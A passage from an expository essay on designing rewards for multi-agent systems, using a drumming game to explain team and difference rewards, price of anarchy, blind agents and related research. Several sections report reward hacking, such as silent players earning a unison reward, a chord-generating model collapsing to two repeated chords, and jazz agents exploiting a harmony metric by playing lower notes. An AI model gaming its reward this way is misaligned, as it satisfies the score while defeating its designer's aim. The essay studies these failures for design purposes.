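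The six equilibria create another difficulty, because the programs have to settle on the same one. If all three start on beat one and react at the same moment, they may all jump to beat two. If they take turns, they need at most two moves, because every move that raises a drummer's reward also raises G by 1. There are also equilibria in which the programs choose at random. In one, each program picks every beat with equal probability and none can do better by favouring a beat, but together they cover only 2.11 beats on average.

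### Paying drummers who keep their tastes

A composer who hires people can't remove their preference for beat one, but she can pay each drummer an amount p for being alone on a beat. In an interlocking pattern, the drummer on beat two then gets 1 + p, and would get 2 by joining the drummer on beat one. Staying is better if p exceeds 1, which makes interlocking a strict equilibrium, meaning that any drummer who deviates alone does worse.

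Below that threshold the payment has no effect, because beat one is still dominant. Above it, the only other equilibria involve random choice. A drummer who shares a beat gets at most 2, and she could always get at least 1 + p by moving to an empty beat.

The payments total more than 3 a bar. An outsider who picked one interlocking pattern in advance could get the drummers to play it for less. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, the minimum is 2, with nothing for the drummer on beat one and 1 for each of the others. That equals the enjoyment the drummers lose by interlocking, since their total falls from 6 to 4. The flat payment costs more, but the composer doesn't have to decide who plays where.

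She could instead fine anyone who shares a beat. A fine above 1 has the same effect on the equilibria, and nobody ever pays it. With a fine, though, the drummers bear the loss of 2 and may prefer another band.

Neither scheme determines who gets beat one. That drummer ends up 1 better off than the other two, so each drummer has a reason to hold out for it. The programs had no such conflict, because the team reward and the difference reward are the same for all six patterns.

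### Twelve drummers

With three drummers, the choice between the team reward and the difference reward hardly matters for learning. If all three choose beats at random, the team reward has a variance of 0.32 and the difference reward has a variance of 0.25.

Now take 12 drummers and 12 beats. Under random play, a given beat stays empty with probability q = (11/12)¹² ≈ 0.352, so G averages 12 − 12q, or about 7.8. Two given beats both stay empty with probability r = (10/12)¹² ≈ 0.112. The variance of the team reward is

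12q(1 − q) + 12 × 11 × (r − q²) ≈ 2.74 − 1.55 = 1.19

A drummer's difference reward is 1 if none of the other 11 drummers chose the same beat and 0 otherwise. It is 1 with probability (11/12)¹¹ ≈ 0.384, so its variance is 0.384 × 0.616 ≈ 0.24.

Switching beats has the same benefit under both rewards, but the team reward varies more, so a program using it needs about five times as many bars to measure that benefit equally well. To estimate the average reward for a beat with a standard error of 0.1, the program has to play that beat about 119 times with the team reward and 24 times with the difference reward. With 120 drummers and 120 beats, the variance of the team reward rises to about 11.7 while that of the difference reward stays near 0.23, a ratio of about 50.

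Some noise remains in the difference reward because the drummers' strokes, unlike the coin-tossing agents' choices, don't simply add up.

The difference reward also indicates whether a program should move. Suppose the 12 drummers have covered 11 of the 12 beats, with two sharing a beat and the other ten each alone on theirs. The team reward gives every drummer 11, while the difference reward gives 1 to each of the ten and 0 to each of the two sharing a beat. Trying beats at random until the bar is full would be slow, since only about one random bar in 18,600 covers all 12 beats.

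### Unison and silence

Suppose the composer now wants the three drummers to play in unison, and lets each of them rest for a whole bar. She gives all three a reward equal to the number of beats on which they all do the same thing. If they all strike only beat one, they earn 3, because they strike the first beat together and rest together on the other two. If nobody plays, they also agree on all three beats and earn 3.

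If each stroke fails to sound one time in ten, silence becomes the better choice, because striking beat one together earns about 2.73 on average, while silence still earns 3.

One repair is to count only beats that all three drummers strike. Silence then earns nothing, but it remains an equilibrium because a drummer who starts playing alone also earns nothing. A better rule gives every drummer a reward equal to the size of the largest group that strikes the same beat. One stroke earns 1, and a second drummer who joins raises the reward to 2. The three unison patterns are then the only equilibria in which no drummer chooses at random.

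Designers of real music systems have had to close loopholes of this kind. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a program to add chords to a melody as a person plays it. Most of its reward came from other trained models, which scored how well the chords fitted the melody. Training on that score alone tends to produce simple, repetitive chords that fit well. Wu and colleagues therefore penalised the program if more than 4 per cent of its frames (sixteenth notes) were silent while the melody was sounding, if it ended before the melody did, or if it played one chord more than four times in a row.

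Those penalties weren't enough. A musician who tried an earlier design, trained with the same penalties, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords would never trigger the rule about repeats. Wu and colleagues' system adds a second model, trained to tell the program's chords from those in real songs, and the program earns a reward when the second model classifies its chords as real. In simulations, removing only the second model made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new system higher than the earlier design for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control, but the two systems were also trained on different songs, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

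### Payoffs written by composers

Composers were writing payoffs for musicians long before anyone trained a program to play. Iannis Xenakis wrote three pieces as games: *Duel* (1959), *Stratégie* (1962) and *Linaia-Agon* (1972). In *Duel*, two conductors each lead an orchestra and choose among six musical events, which Xenakis called tactics. A matrix gives the points for every pair of tactics. According to *On Xenakis's Games of Musical Strategy* (Kalonaris, 2022), the points reflect Xenakis's own judgement of how good each pair is, adjusted to make the contest fair. Xenakis took responsibility for the beauty or ugliness of the result and said the winner had merely "better followed the rules imposed by the composer".

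The games are zero-sum, so one conductor's gain is the other's loss. If the points still reflect Xenakis's judgement after the adjustment, one conductor earns them for pairs of tactics that Xenakis liked and the other for pairs that he liked less. This differs greatly from a team reward, which both conductors would share. The payoffs add up to the same total for every pair, so the total can't measure the quality of the music. Xenakis could influence quality only by changing how often each pair would occur. His matrices have no equilibrium in fixed tactics, so he calculated how often each conductor should choose each tactic at random. In *Duel*, for example, one conductor should play the first tactic a quarter of the time.

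Kalonaris objects that Xenakis never specified whether the conductors choose at the same time or in turn. Parts of the instructions imply simultaneous choices, but a coin toss also decides who starts. A conductor who has already heard the other's tactic can pick the best reply instead of using Xenakis's probabilities. So how the conductors should play depends on the order of moves as well as the payoffs.

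Kalonaris also had learning programs play *Duel* for 200 rounds. They repeated the same tactic for long stretches, and he suggests that numerically optimal play may be dull to listen to. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because in a game without an equilibrium in fixed tactics, at least one of two players who keep repeating themselves could gain by switching. The monotony therefore seems to come from the learning method or the small number of rounds. Conductors who followed Xenakis's probabilities would vary their tactics.

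His doubts about motivation are more persuasive. He argues that imaginary points may matter less to musicians than how the music sounds and how it feels to play together. In the terms of the drumming game, Xenakis added a reward to the conductors' existing tastes, and nobody knows whether that reward was above the threshold.

In 2008, Leslie and Hassanpour proposed smaller games in *A Game Theoretical Model for Musical Interaction*. They considered Xenakis's games too large for the players to work out a strategy; in *Stratégie*, each conductor has 19 options, which makes 361 pairs. Leslie and Hassanpour wanted to let a composer "coax" behaviour from players without writing it into the score. In their opening example, one player chooses between piano and trombone and the other between flute and trumpet. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

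| | Flute | Trumpet |
|---|---|---|
| **Piano** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Trombone** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player's payoff in this game depends only on what the other player does. The first player gets 1 if the second takes the flute and 0 if the second takes the trumpet, whether the first takes the piano or the trombone. The same is true the other way round. All four cells of the table are therefore equilibria, and neither player has an incentive to choose the quiet instrument, piano for the first and flute for the second. Leslie and Hassanpour write that the game encourages the players to choose these instruments and predict that they will learn to do so, but the table doesn't support this.

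Players who remember past rounds could still enforce quiet playing by answering a trumpet with a trombone. But such threats could support loud playing equally well, and the composer wouldn't have chosen which of the two occurs. Swapping the two numbers within the top right cell, and the two within the bottom left, easily repairs the table. Each player then gets 1 for playing quietly and 0 for playing loudly, so choosing a quiet instrument is dominant.

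Another of their games contains the unison loophole. On each beat, both players either play a note or rest. The first player scores when exactly one of them plays, and the second scores when they do the same thing, even if both rest. The loophole does little harm here because the players' aims are opposed, so the first player would break any lasting silence by playing a note. In the only equilibrium, each player plays at random half the time, which on average makes half the beats solos, a quarter duets and a quarter silent.

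Leslie and Hassanpour also simulated players who learn. Each player has an imaginary urn with balls for each of two notes and draws a ball to decide what to play. It then adds balls for that note in proportion to the payoff, so successful notes become more likely. They tried this on a version of a well-known game called the Battle of the Sexes:

| | G | F sharp |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
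| **C sharp** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Both players want to match, but the first prefers C sharp with F sharp and the second prefers C with G. Human drummers have the same conflict over beat one. About half the simulation runs ended with C and G, and the rest with C sharp and F sharp. A composer who uses this table can be fairly sure of getting a matching pair but can't predict which one.

Leslie and Hassanpour describe this as convergence to the game's unique mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. That must be a mistake. In the mixed equilibrium, the first player chooses C a third of the time and the second chooses G two-thirds of the time, so they match on only four beats in nine, whereas players who have settled on one pair match on every beat.

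### Players that share a score

Goldman, Gang and colleagues, in *NetNeg*, built a system that comes close to the team reward. Two programs compose a piece for two voices in a sixteenth-century style, and each chooses the notes of one voice. Goldman and colleagues distinguish agents designed together for a common goal from agents that different designers have built, which may pursue their own interests. Their two voices are of the first kind, and both use the same utility:

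(recommendation for note 1 × recommendation for note 2 + bonus for contrary motion) × legality

The recommendations come from a neural network trained on melodies in the style. The bonus is positive when the voices don't move in the same direction, and larger when the distance between them changes slightly. Legality is 1 if the pair of notes follows the rules of the style and 0 if it doesn't, so a forbidden pair is ruled out however strongly the network recommends it.

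The programs compare every combination of their 13 possible notes each and take the best, so they don't have to learn how much each one contributed to a good pair. This is practical for 169 pairs, but twelve drummers who each choose one of 12 beats have almost nine trillion joint actions. Designers of larger systems therefore use rewards that each program can learn from separately.

The piece can fail even when the programs choose the best pair of notes at every step, because they maximise the score for the next pair while the composer cares about the whole piece. When Goldman and colleagues ran the programs without the network's advice, the result was repetitive. They also saw melodies reach a point where no legal pair of notes remained, and got round some of these dead ends by letting the programs choose a lower-scoring pair.

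A jazz duet is harder to score because it has no such rulebook. In *Reinforcement Learning Jazz Improvisation*, Tapiavala, Piesner and colleagues (2024) tried to write a payoff for one. Two simulated players each choose a note on each of 768 beats, over the chords of a 12-bar blues. The payoff combines scores for variety and harmony, and is set so that two players choosing at random get roughly zero. Tapiavala and colleagues tested every pairing of nine strategies 100 times and report one average payoff per pair.

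In the best pair, which scored 0.53, one player learned from past payoffs which notes of the current chord to favour, and the other changed its note by a small step or a large leap depending on the last payoff. Two copies of a strategy that tries to harmonise with the partner's last note averaged only 0.13, and their results varied more than those of any other pair. If their opening notes clash, each player keeps responding to a note that was itself a poor response.

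A high payoff does not necessarily mean good jazz, however, and Tapiavala and colleagues point out two flaws themselves. They first measured variety by the variance of the note counts. If a player has struck A ten times and nothing else, another A makes the counts more unequal, which raises the variance. This measure rewarded repetition, so they replaced it with one that is highest when all notes occur equally often.

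The harmony score has a flaw that was left in place. It reduces the ratio of two frequencies to its simplest form and adds the two numbers, and a lower total counts as more harmonious. Notes at 440 and 660 hertz have the ratio 2:3 and score 5. Notes at 440 and 661 hertz, which few listeners could tell apart from the first pair, score 1,101 because their ratio doesn't simplify. Two clashing notes at the bottom of the piano, 28 and 29 hertz, score only 57. A player can therefore improve its score by moving down the keyboard, and the notes of several successful strategies got lower over time.

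### An auction without payments

SoloJam is a system for people with little musical training, who take turns to play rhythmic solos. Chandra, Nymoen and colleagues (2012), in *Enabling Participants to Play Rhythmic Solos Within a Group via Auctions*, wanted each new soloist to play a slight variation on the previous solo, with no central authority deciding who goes next. A rhythm is a row of eight ones and zeros, where a one means a stroke. Each participant's device calculates a utility for its current rhythm:

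u = c / ((1 + aD)(1 + bT))

D is the number of places where a participant's rhythm differs from the soloist's, and T is the number of bars the participant has been playing the solo. The utility is highest for close imitations and falls the longer a soloist plays. In every bar the other devices bid their utilities, and the highest bidder takes over if its bid exceeds the soloist's utility.

Chandra and colleagues first tested this with three artificial players that changed their rhythms at random and kept the improvements, using c = 2 and b = 0.05. With a = 1, the highest permitted bid is 1, for a rhythm that differs from the solo in one place. The soloist's utility, 2/(1 + 0.05T), drops below 1 after 20 bars, so solos should last about 21 bars. Both complete solos that they print are exactly that long. With a = 0, a rhythm's distance from the solo doesn't matter. Every player except the one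 that has just finished a solo bids 2, so the solo changes hands after every bar and no player has a reason to change its rhythm.

Two extra clauses in the utility function stop all three players from repeating one rhythm for ever. Without them, the best bid would be an exact copy of the solo. Chandra and colleagues give a bid zero utility if it is too close to the soloist's rhythm, which at these settings rules out only exact copies. They also give zero utility to a player that handed over the solo in the previous bar, because its rhythm would already be a close variation on the new solo.

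SoloJam's designers chose a second-price auction because it makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, but that depends on the winner paying, and nobody in SoloJam pays anything. Without payment, anyone who wanted the solo could win it by inflating their bid. This doesn't matter in SoloJam because the devices calculate the bids. When people play, they shake a handheld device to make a rhythm, and they can raise their bid only by making a better one. The designers wrote the utility function and had no private information to elicit, so they could have compared the utilities directly without an auction.

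### A robot that plays a written part

In *Robot Drummer*, Shahid, Braghin and Roveda (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot to play the drum parts of more than 30 rock and metal songs. The robot has two sticks and up to six drums and cymbals, and a digital score specifies which of them to strike and when. This setup uses the written-part reward on a larger scale. A single program moves both of the robot's arms, so there are no separate agents to coordinate.

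| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct strike | +1 |
| Strike on a wrong drum | −0.5 |
| Missed strike | −2 |
| Distance from each stick to the nearest target when a strike is due | −1 × distance |

Two more small penalties discourage jerky movement. Shahid and colleagues measured performance with an F1 score, which is 1 if the robot makes every written strike and no others. On "Livin' on a Prayer" it averaged 0.35 when the reward counted only correct strikes, 0.62 when they added the penalty for wrong strikes, and 0.89 when they also added the penalty for missed strikes. The three rewards ranked in the same order on the other songs in this test. A reward for correct notes alone was therefore a poor description of playing the part, even though the robot had a complete musical score to follow.

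The robot learned which hand to use during training, since the reward does not specify it. It crossed its arms to reach distant drums. It usually struck the snare drum with the right stick, but switched to the left when a cymbal stroke on the right immediately followed. Two separately trained arms would have needed something like the team reward to coordinate in this way.

A written part can also be impossible to play in full. In "Smells Like Teen Spirit", about 14 per cent of the time steps require more than two strikes at once, so a robot with two sticks has to miss some of them. Its F1 score on that song was 0.71, the lowest of all the songs. On "Roxanne", where strokes on different drums follow each other very quickly, the robot stayed near the frequently used hi-hat and missed most of the strokes on one of the cymbals. Fifteen listeners rated the robot's playing 3.7 out of 5 for timing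 but 2.5 for naturalness. The lower naturalness score is unsurprising, since the reward contains nothing about feel and the simulation ignored how hard each stroke should be.

### Ensembles that run on rules

A designer can also make drummers' parts interlock without rewarding the drummers. Eigenfeldt's *Multi-agency and Real-time Composition* describes Kinetic Engine, a virtual percussion ensemble in which each player's role depends on its instrument. A bass drum plays seldom and stresses the downbeat, while a shaker plays often and off the beat. Players also have personalities, which are settings for traits such as confidence, sociability and commitment.

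A separate program called the Conductor compares the number of notes, or density, with a target that Eigenfeldt sets during the performance, and sends messages such as "way too low". Players respond at different speeds by joining in or adding notes. Once the density is about right, pairs of players adjust their patterns to each other every few beats, until the patterns either interlock or resemble each other. The density target is a crude system objective that rules out silence. But no player receives or learns from a reward, and the interlocking comes from rules that Eigenfeldt wrote by hand. The rhythmic part of the system took him almost two years.

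Some players have a high setting for mischief, and stop or start without warning to upset a settled pattern. Players in an interlocking equilibrium would repeat the same bar forever, so a composer who wants the music to develop has to disturb the equilibrium or choose an objective that covers more than one bar.

The Beatbots, a percussion quartet of small rolling robots, also have no rewards, though they might look like a physical version of the drumming game. In *The Beatbots*, Pu, Snyder and Leonard (2025) placed each robot in a square pen walled with frame drums and tambourines, which it plays by bumping into them. Musicians supplied the robots' 25 patterns. Each robot picks its next pattern at random from a list that depends on its previous pattern and, for the three followers, on what the leader is playing. People can override these choices from a piano keyboard, whose keys make the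 robots spin, circle, change instruments, stop or restart.

The robots soon drifted out of time with one another, even at a slow 60 beats a minute. A reward for staying together would have scored this as a failure. Pu and colleagues played the result to the three musicians advising them, who liked the drift and urged them to keep it.

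## How good an outcome designed utilities can guarantee

A designer who writes every agent's utility function still doesn't choose which Nash equilibrium the agents reach. When the drummers had the team reward, every equilibrium without random choice produced a full bar, but other games have both good and bad equilibria.

The price of anarchy measures this risk. It is the value of the system objective at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible value, so a ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Here, both cover only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random. For a class of games, each ratio is the one for the worst game in the class, so it is a guarantee for every game in the class.

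### A covering game with a bad equilibrium

In a covering game, each agent chooses from its own list of resources, and G is the total value of the resources that at least one agent chooses, so a second agent on the same resource adds nothing. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives the example of drones watching the edge of a wildfire. The drummers' game is a covering game in which every drummer can choose any beat and each beat is worth 1.

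Suppose agent A can choose resource r1 or r2, each worth 1, and agent B can choose r1 or r3, where r3 is worth 0. Each agent's utility is its marginal contribution, which is the difference reward with absence as the default. An agent therefore earns the value of its resource if it is the only one to choose it, and 0 if both choose it. Each cell lists A's utility first.

| | B on r1 | B on r3 |
|---|---|---|
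| **A on r1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **A on r2** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The best joint action puts A on r2 and B on r1, for a total of 2. Putting A on r1 and B on r3 is also an equilibrium, because A would still get 1 by moving and B would still get 0. Its total is only 1, so the game's price of anarchy is 1/2. The bad equilibrium can occur without ties. If r2 is worth 0.99 and r3 is worth 0.01, each agent would get less by moving alone, and the total is 1.01 when it could be 1.99.

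The team reward has the same weakness, because G rises only if both agents move. Agents that could agree to move together would avoid this problem. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) studies agents that choose in groups. The guarantee reaches 1 when the group includes every agent, but the agents then no longer decide separately.

Under marginal contribution, every equilibrium of a covering game achieves at least half the best possible total. When each agent picks one resource, the proof compares an equilibrium of total value W with the best allocation. Each resource that the best allocation covers but the equilibrium leaves empty can be paired with a different agent that could move there and earn the resource's full value. At equilibrium that agent has no reason to move, so its current reward must be at least as large. The rewards add up to at most W, because only agents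 that are alone on a resource earn anything. The empty resources are therefore worth at most W together, and the best total is at most 2W. Vetta proved in 2002 that the same bound holds for all submodular objectives (those with diminishing returns) in which an extra agent never lowers the total.

The designer can remove the bad equilibrium in the example by giving each agent half of a resource's value when two agents share it. B then gets 1/2 by joining A on r1. This cuts A's reward to 1/2, so A moves to r2 for a reward of 1. The best joint action is now the only equilibrium.

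### The best local rule

Rewarding agents for sharing creates a different problem. Suppose agent C can choose only r1, worth 1, while agent D can choose r1 or r4, worth 0.4. Under the half-share rule, D chooses r1 because half of it is worth 0.5, so the total is 1 when it could be 1.4. Under marginal contribution, D would choose r4.

To compare such rules, let f(j) be the fraction of a resource's value that each agent receives when j agents choose it, with f(1) = 1. Such a rule is local, because an agent needs to know only the values of its own resources and how many agents are on them. The designer can also write it without knowing which resources exist or who can reach them. When at most two agents can share a resource, the formulas that Ramaswamy and colleagues prove reduce to

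price of anarchy = 1 / (1 + max{1 − f(2), f(2)})

price of stability = 1 / (1 + f(2))

| Share for each of two agents, f(2) | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (marginal contribution) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A larger share improves the worst equilibrium and damages the best one. Beyond 1/2, both get worse.

For larger groups, Gairing (2009), in *Covering Games*, derived the rule with the highest price of anarchy. If up to ten agents can share a resource, the rule gives each agent 0.418 of its value when two share it, 0.254 when three do, and 0.065 when ten do. The guarantee is 0.667 when at most two agents can share and 0.636 when at most three can, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, as the number grows. By the same formulas, an equal split guarantees only 0.526 for ten agents, falling towards 1/2 for larger groups.

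Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e on every covering problem, so designed utilities with this guarantee match the best a central planner could offer in reasonable time. The comparison is a little generous to the agents, because they have to reach an equilibrium first. According to *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, finding an equilibrium can be hard in general but is manageable when the agents' options have a suitable structure. *Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) notes that agents with little time or computing power may stop before they reach one. The designer may then want different utilities, because *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) describes a trade-off between doing well after one round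 of moves and doing well at equilibrium.

Gairing's rule depends on the largest number of agents that can share a resource, which the designer may not know. *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) analyses the risk of guessing it. Suppose the designer knows that the number is at most ten and suspects that it is two. Designing for ten guarantees 0.632 whatever the true number is. By the paper's formulas, designing for two, with the best possible shares for larger groups, guarantees 0.667 if the number is two and about 0.59 if it is larger, even if it is only three. The paper also gives an algorithm that lets the agents learn the number as they go, with a guarantee at least as good as if the designer had known it from the start.

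### Escaping the trade-off

The trade-off between guarantees for the worst and best equilibria persists for groups of any size. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider local rules under which shares never rise as more agents join. They prove that any such rule with a price of anarchy above 1/2 has a price of stability below 1, so in some games the best allocation is not an equilibrium. In large groups, a rule with the highest price of anarchy, 1 − 1/e, also has a price of stability of 1 − 1/e.

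Giving agents more information removes the conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent switch between marginal contribution and Gairing's rule. The agent compares the best resource on its own list that no other agent covers with the best uncovered resource in a wider set. This set includes the options of agents whose places the agent could share, the options of agents whose places those agents could share, and so on. If the wider set has a better one, the agent uses Gairing's rule. Otherwise, it uses marginal contribution.

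In the first example, B is stuck on the worthless r3 while A could move to the empty r2. B therefore uses Gairing's rule and joins A on r1, which drives A to r2. In the second example, C has no other resource to move to, so D uses marginal contribution and stays on r4. An agent joins another agent's resource only when the other agent might have a better one to move to. This switching rule has a price of stability of 1 and the same price of anarchy as Gairing's rule, but the agents have to share information about empty resources across the system.

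### Computing the best utilities

Many objectives are not covering problems. If several vehicles attack the same target and each succeeds with probability p, a second vehicle adds something, but less than the first. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* treats any objective in which j agents on a resource of value v produce v·w(j) and each receives v·f(j). With at most n agents, the designer can find the best f by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

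minimise μ, subject to w(x + z) − μ·w(x + y) + y·f(x + y) − z·f(x + y + 1) ≤ 0

The unknowns are μ and the n values of f, and the price of anarchy is 1/μ. Each constraint compares an equilibrium with the best allocation on a single resource, which x agents use in both allocations, y only in the equilibrium and z only in the best allocation. There is one constraint for each combination of x, y and z that matters, and the number of constraints grows with n², regardless of how many actions each agent has.

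Suppose each agent considers switching alone from its equilibrium action to its action in the best allocation. In the constraint for a resource, the last two terms are the rewards that agents would give up on that resource minus the rewards they would gain there. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so the sum of these terms over all resources, weighted by value, is at least zero. Adding up the constraints with the same weights then shows that the best total is at most μ times the equilibrium total.

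For a covering game with two agents, w(1) = w(2) = 1. With f(1) = 1, two constraints determine the answer:

μ ≥ 2 − f(2), from y = 1, z = 1, x = 0

μ ≥ 1 + f(2), from y = 1, z = 0, x = 1

The first constraint describes r1 in the game between A and B, where A occupies it in the bad equilibrium and B in the best allocation. The second describes r1 in the game between C and D, where both occupy it in equilibrium but only C does in the best allocation. The program identifies both kinds of bad game without either being specified in advance. The smallest μ that satisfies both constraints is 3/2, at f(2) = 1/2, which gives the price of anarchy of 2/3 in the table.

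*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* also compares rules for up to 20 agents and objectives of the form w(j) = jᵈ, with d between 0 and 1. The computed rule has a better guarantee than marginal contribution or an equal split.

### Whether rewards have to add up

Utilities are budget-balanced if they add up to G for every joint action. The equal split is the only rule of the form v·f(j) with this property. Marginal contribution is not budget-balanced, because two agents on a resource worth 1 both receive nothing.

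Marden and Wierman proved two limits on utilities that are local, scalable (still working when resources or agents change) and budget-balanced. First, the designer can't ensure that the best allocation is always an equilibrium. The game between C and D shows this for the equal split. Second, to ensure that some equilibrium exists, the designer has to compute a Shapley value, which is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could arrive. This is easy if only the number of agents matters, because the Shapley value is then the equal split. If the agents differ, the Shapley value can depend on the value of every possible group, and each extra agent doubles the number of groups. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) shows that the only budget-balanced rules that guarantee an equilibrium in every game are a family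 of weighted Shapley values.

Both limits disappear if utilities can also depend on a state, a variable with information beyond the current joint action. *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (Marden and Wierman, 2009) had already proposed this as a way to make the best allocation an equilibrium. For example, suppose the state records which agent reached each resource first, and that agent receives the resource's whole value. The utilities then add up to G. D gets nothing by joining C on r1, so it stays on r4, as it should. But this state doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If A reached r1 first, B has no reason to leave r3, and the guarantee is still 1/2.

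A designer of programs can also avoid both limits by dropping budget balance. Marginal contribution guarantees that an equilibrium exists, as Gopalakrishnan (2013) notes, and like any aligned reward it makes the best allocation an equilibrium. Paccagnan and Marden write that a rule against overpaying agents may matter in economic applications but is "irrelevant in the design of engineering systems". That seems right for rewards that are only numbers in a program, because nobody has to fund them. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues proved the conflict between the worst and the best equilibrium without assuming budget balance, so dropping it does not remove that conflict.

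Real payments have constraints that a program's rewards do not. *Compensation Design* (2026) considers an employer with a limited budget who can't charge workers. In one example, worker a has a cost of working and produces 1 alone, while worker b has no cost but ruins whatever a does. If what a is paid when both work exceeds a's cost, both working is an equilibrium; otherwise, b working alone is. The employer gets nothing in either equilibrium, so no payment rule offers any guarantee unless the employer can exclude b. The programmer of two artificial workers could instead give b a reward of −1 for working.

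### Agents that cannot observe one another

All these guarantees assume that each agent knows how many others are using its resources, which a drone with a broken radio, for example, may not know. Researchers call an agent blind if it can't observe the others, and usually assume that it acts as if it were alone.

Suppose one working agent can choose only r0, worth 1, and each of ten blind agents can choose r0 or a resource of its own worth 0.9. Every blind agent chooses r0, so the total is 1 instead of a possible 10. With k blind agents, marginal contribution guarantees 1/(k + 1), or 1/11 here. A single blind agent therefore leaves the guarantee at 1/2, and each additional one lowers it.

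Seaton and Brown (2021), in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games*, argue that such bad cases are fragile. They let D be the smallest total increase in resource values that would make a best allocation an equilibrium, and prove that the price of anarchy is at least 1/(k + 1 − D), up to a maximum of 1/2. In the example, raising each private resource from 0.9 to 1 would be enough, so D = 1 and the bound is 1/10, which is what the agents achieve. Only games with D close to 0 can come close to 1/11, and in those games a tiny change in values would make a best allocation an equilibrium. But outcomes can be almost as bad in games where a tiny change wouldn't help. In the example, every blind agent clearly prefers r0 to a private resource worth 0.9, and the agents lose nine-tenths of the best total.

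A better reward rule can't restore the guarantee lost when agents don't observe each other, either. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, extended the linear program to any pattern of who observes whom. They proved that if even one agent can't observe one other agent, no rule of the form v·f(j) guarantees more than 1/2 in covering games, even if the designer gives agents different rules. Gairing's rule therefore has an advantage over marginal contribution only when every agent observes every other. If k of the n agents are blind and the rest observe everyone, the best possible guarantee is the larger of 1/(k + 1) and 1/n, and marginal contribution achieves it. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) had reached the same conclusion from numerical examples.

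The guarantee depends more on which links are missing than on how many. Singh and Brown show that marginal contribution still guarantees 1/2 if at least one agent in every pair observes the other. Suppose 100 agents stand in a line and each observes only those ahead of it. Half of the 9,900 possible links are missing, but the guarantee is still 1/2. If instead five of the 100 agents are blind, only 495 links are missing, but the guarantee drops to 1/6 because neither agent in any pair of blind agents observes the other.

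The best guarantee also depends on the objective. When extra agents on a resource still add substantial value, as with w(j) = j^0.75, Singh and Brown calculate that the best guarantee stays above 1/2 even if every agent is blind. The rule designed for full communication also remains close to the best one after failures. For objectives with increasing returns, the best guarantee is n/w(n) with or without communication. With w(j) = j², for example, ten agents have a guarantee of only 1/10.

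Agents might also change their own utilities when they lose contact. Brown, Seaton and Marden show in *Robust Networked Multiagent Optimization* that, for submodular objectives, agents can do this independently so that the guarantee declines gradually as they lose information.

### Adding noise

Agents that sometimes choose a slightly worse action may escape a bad equilibrium. In the game between A and B with r2 worth 0.99, A loses only 0.01 by moving to r2, and B then has a reason to take r1. *ABRA* (Singh and Brown, 2026) uses this idea in a learning rule for two agents with marginal-contribution utilities and a submodular objective. The agents take turns at random. Each takes a best action with probability p and otherwise picks another action whose reward is within β of the best, on a scale where the best total is 1. If the agents settle on one joint action, its value is above 1/2 + β,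 so with β = 0.2 they can't settle on anything worth 0.7 or less.

The agents may never settle on one joint action, though, and more noise widens the range of joint actions they can keep visiting. With β = 0.2, they could keep returning to joint actions worth as little as 0.2. In a simulated game, the lowest value they could keep returning to was 0.4, but the average was above 0.7 when p was at least 0.3.

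Noise can also help blind agents. Seaton and Brown simulated log-linear learning, in which a setting called temperature controls how often agents choose actions with lower rewards. In a game much like the one with r0, the average total rose from 9 per cent of the best possible total at low temperatures to 46 per cent at a well-chosen temperature. It fell at still higher temperatures because agents wasted turns on worthless resources.

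A designer can't always change the temperature when communication fails. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) therefore looks for one temperature that works whether or not communication fails. In its test game of 100 agents, 99 could choose a shared resource worth 1, private resources worth 0.75 and 0.25, or one of 25 nearly worthless ones. At a temperature of 0.107, the agents lost 3 per cent of the best total when communication worked. When all were blind, they achieved about 10 per cent of the best total, compared with about 1 per cent without noise.

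Hill and colleagues prove that in every covering game where each agent picks one resource, the designer can choose a temperature that keeps the total arbitrarily close to the best when communication works and above zero when it fails. But for any temperature, there are games in which agents that cannot communicate achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total, because they have too many nearly worthless resources to choose from. Earlier randomised methods secure about 63 per cent of the best total without communication, but they do no better when communication is restored.

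## When the reward differs from the designer's aim

A guarantee about the system objective G is of little use if G leaves out something the designer cares about. The guarantee also assumes that the agents act on the rewards she wrote. A composer might want a rhythm that listeners enjoy and reward each program for striking an empty beat, but a program might learn only to strike beat three. Her aim, the reward she coded and the program's learned behavior can all differ. When silent drummers earned the full reward for unison, the coded reward differed from the aim.

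### Whether a reward can express every aim

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward can express the goal if the preference meets five conditions:

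- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
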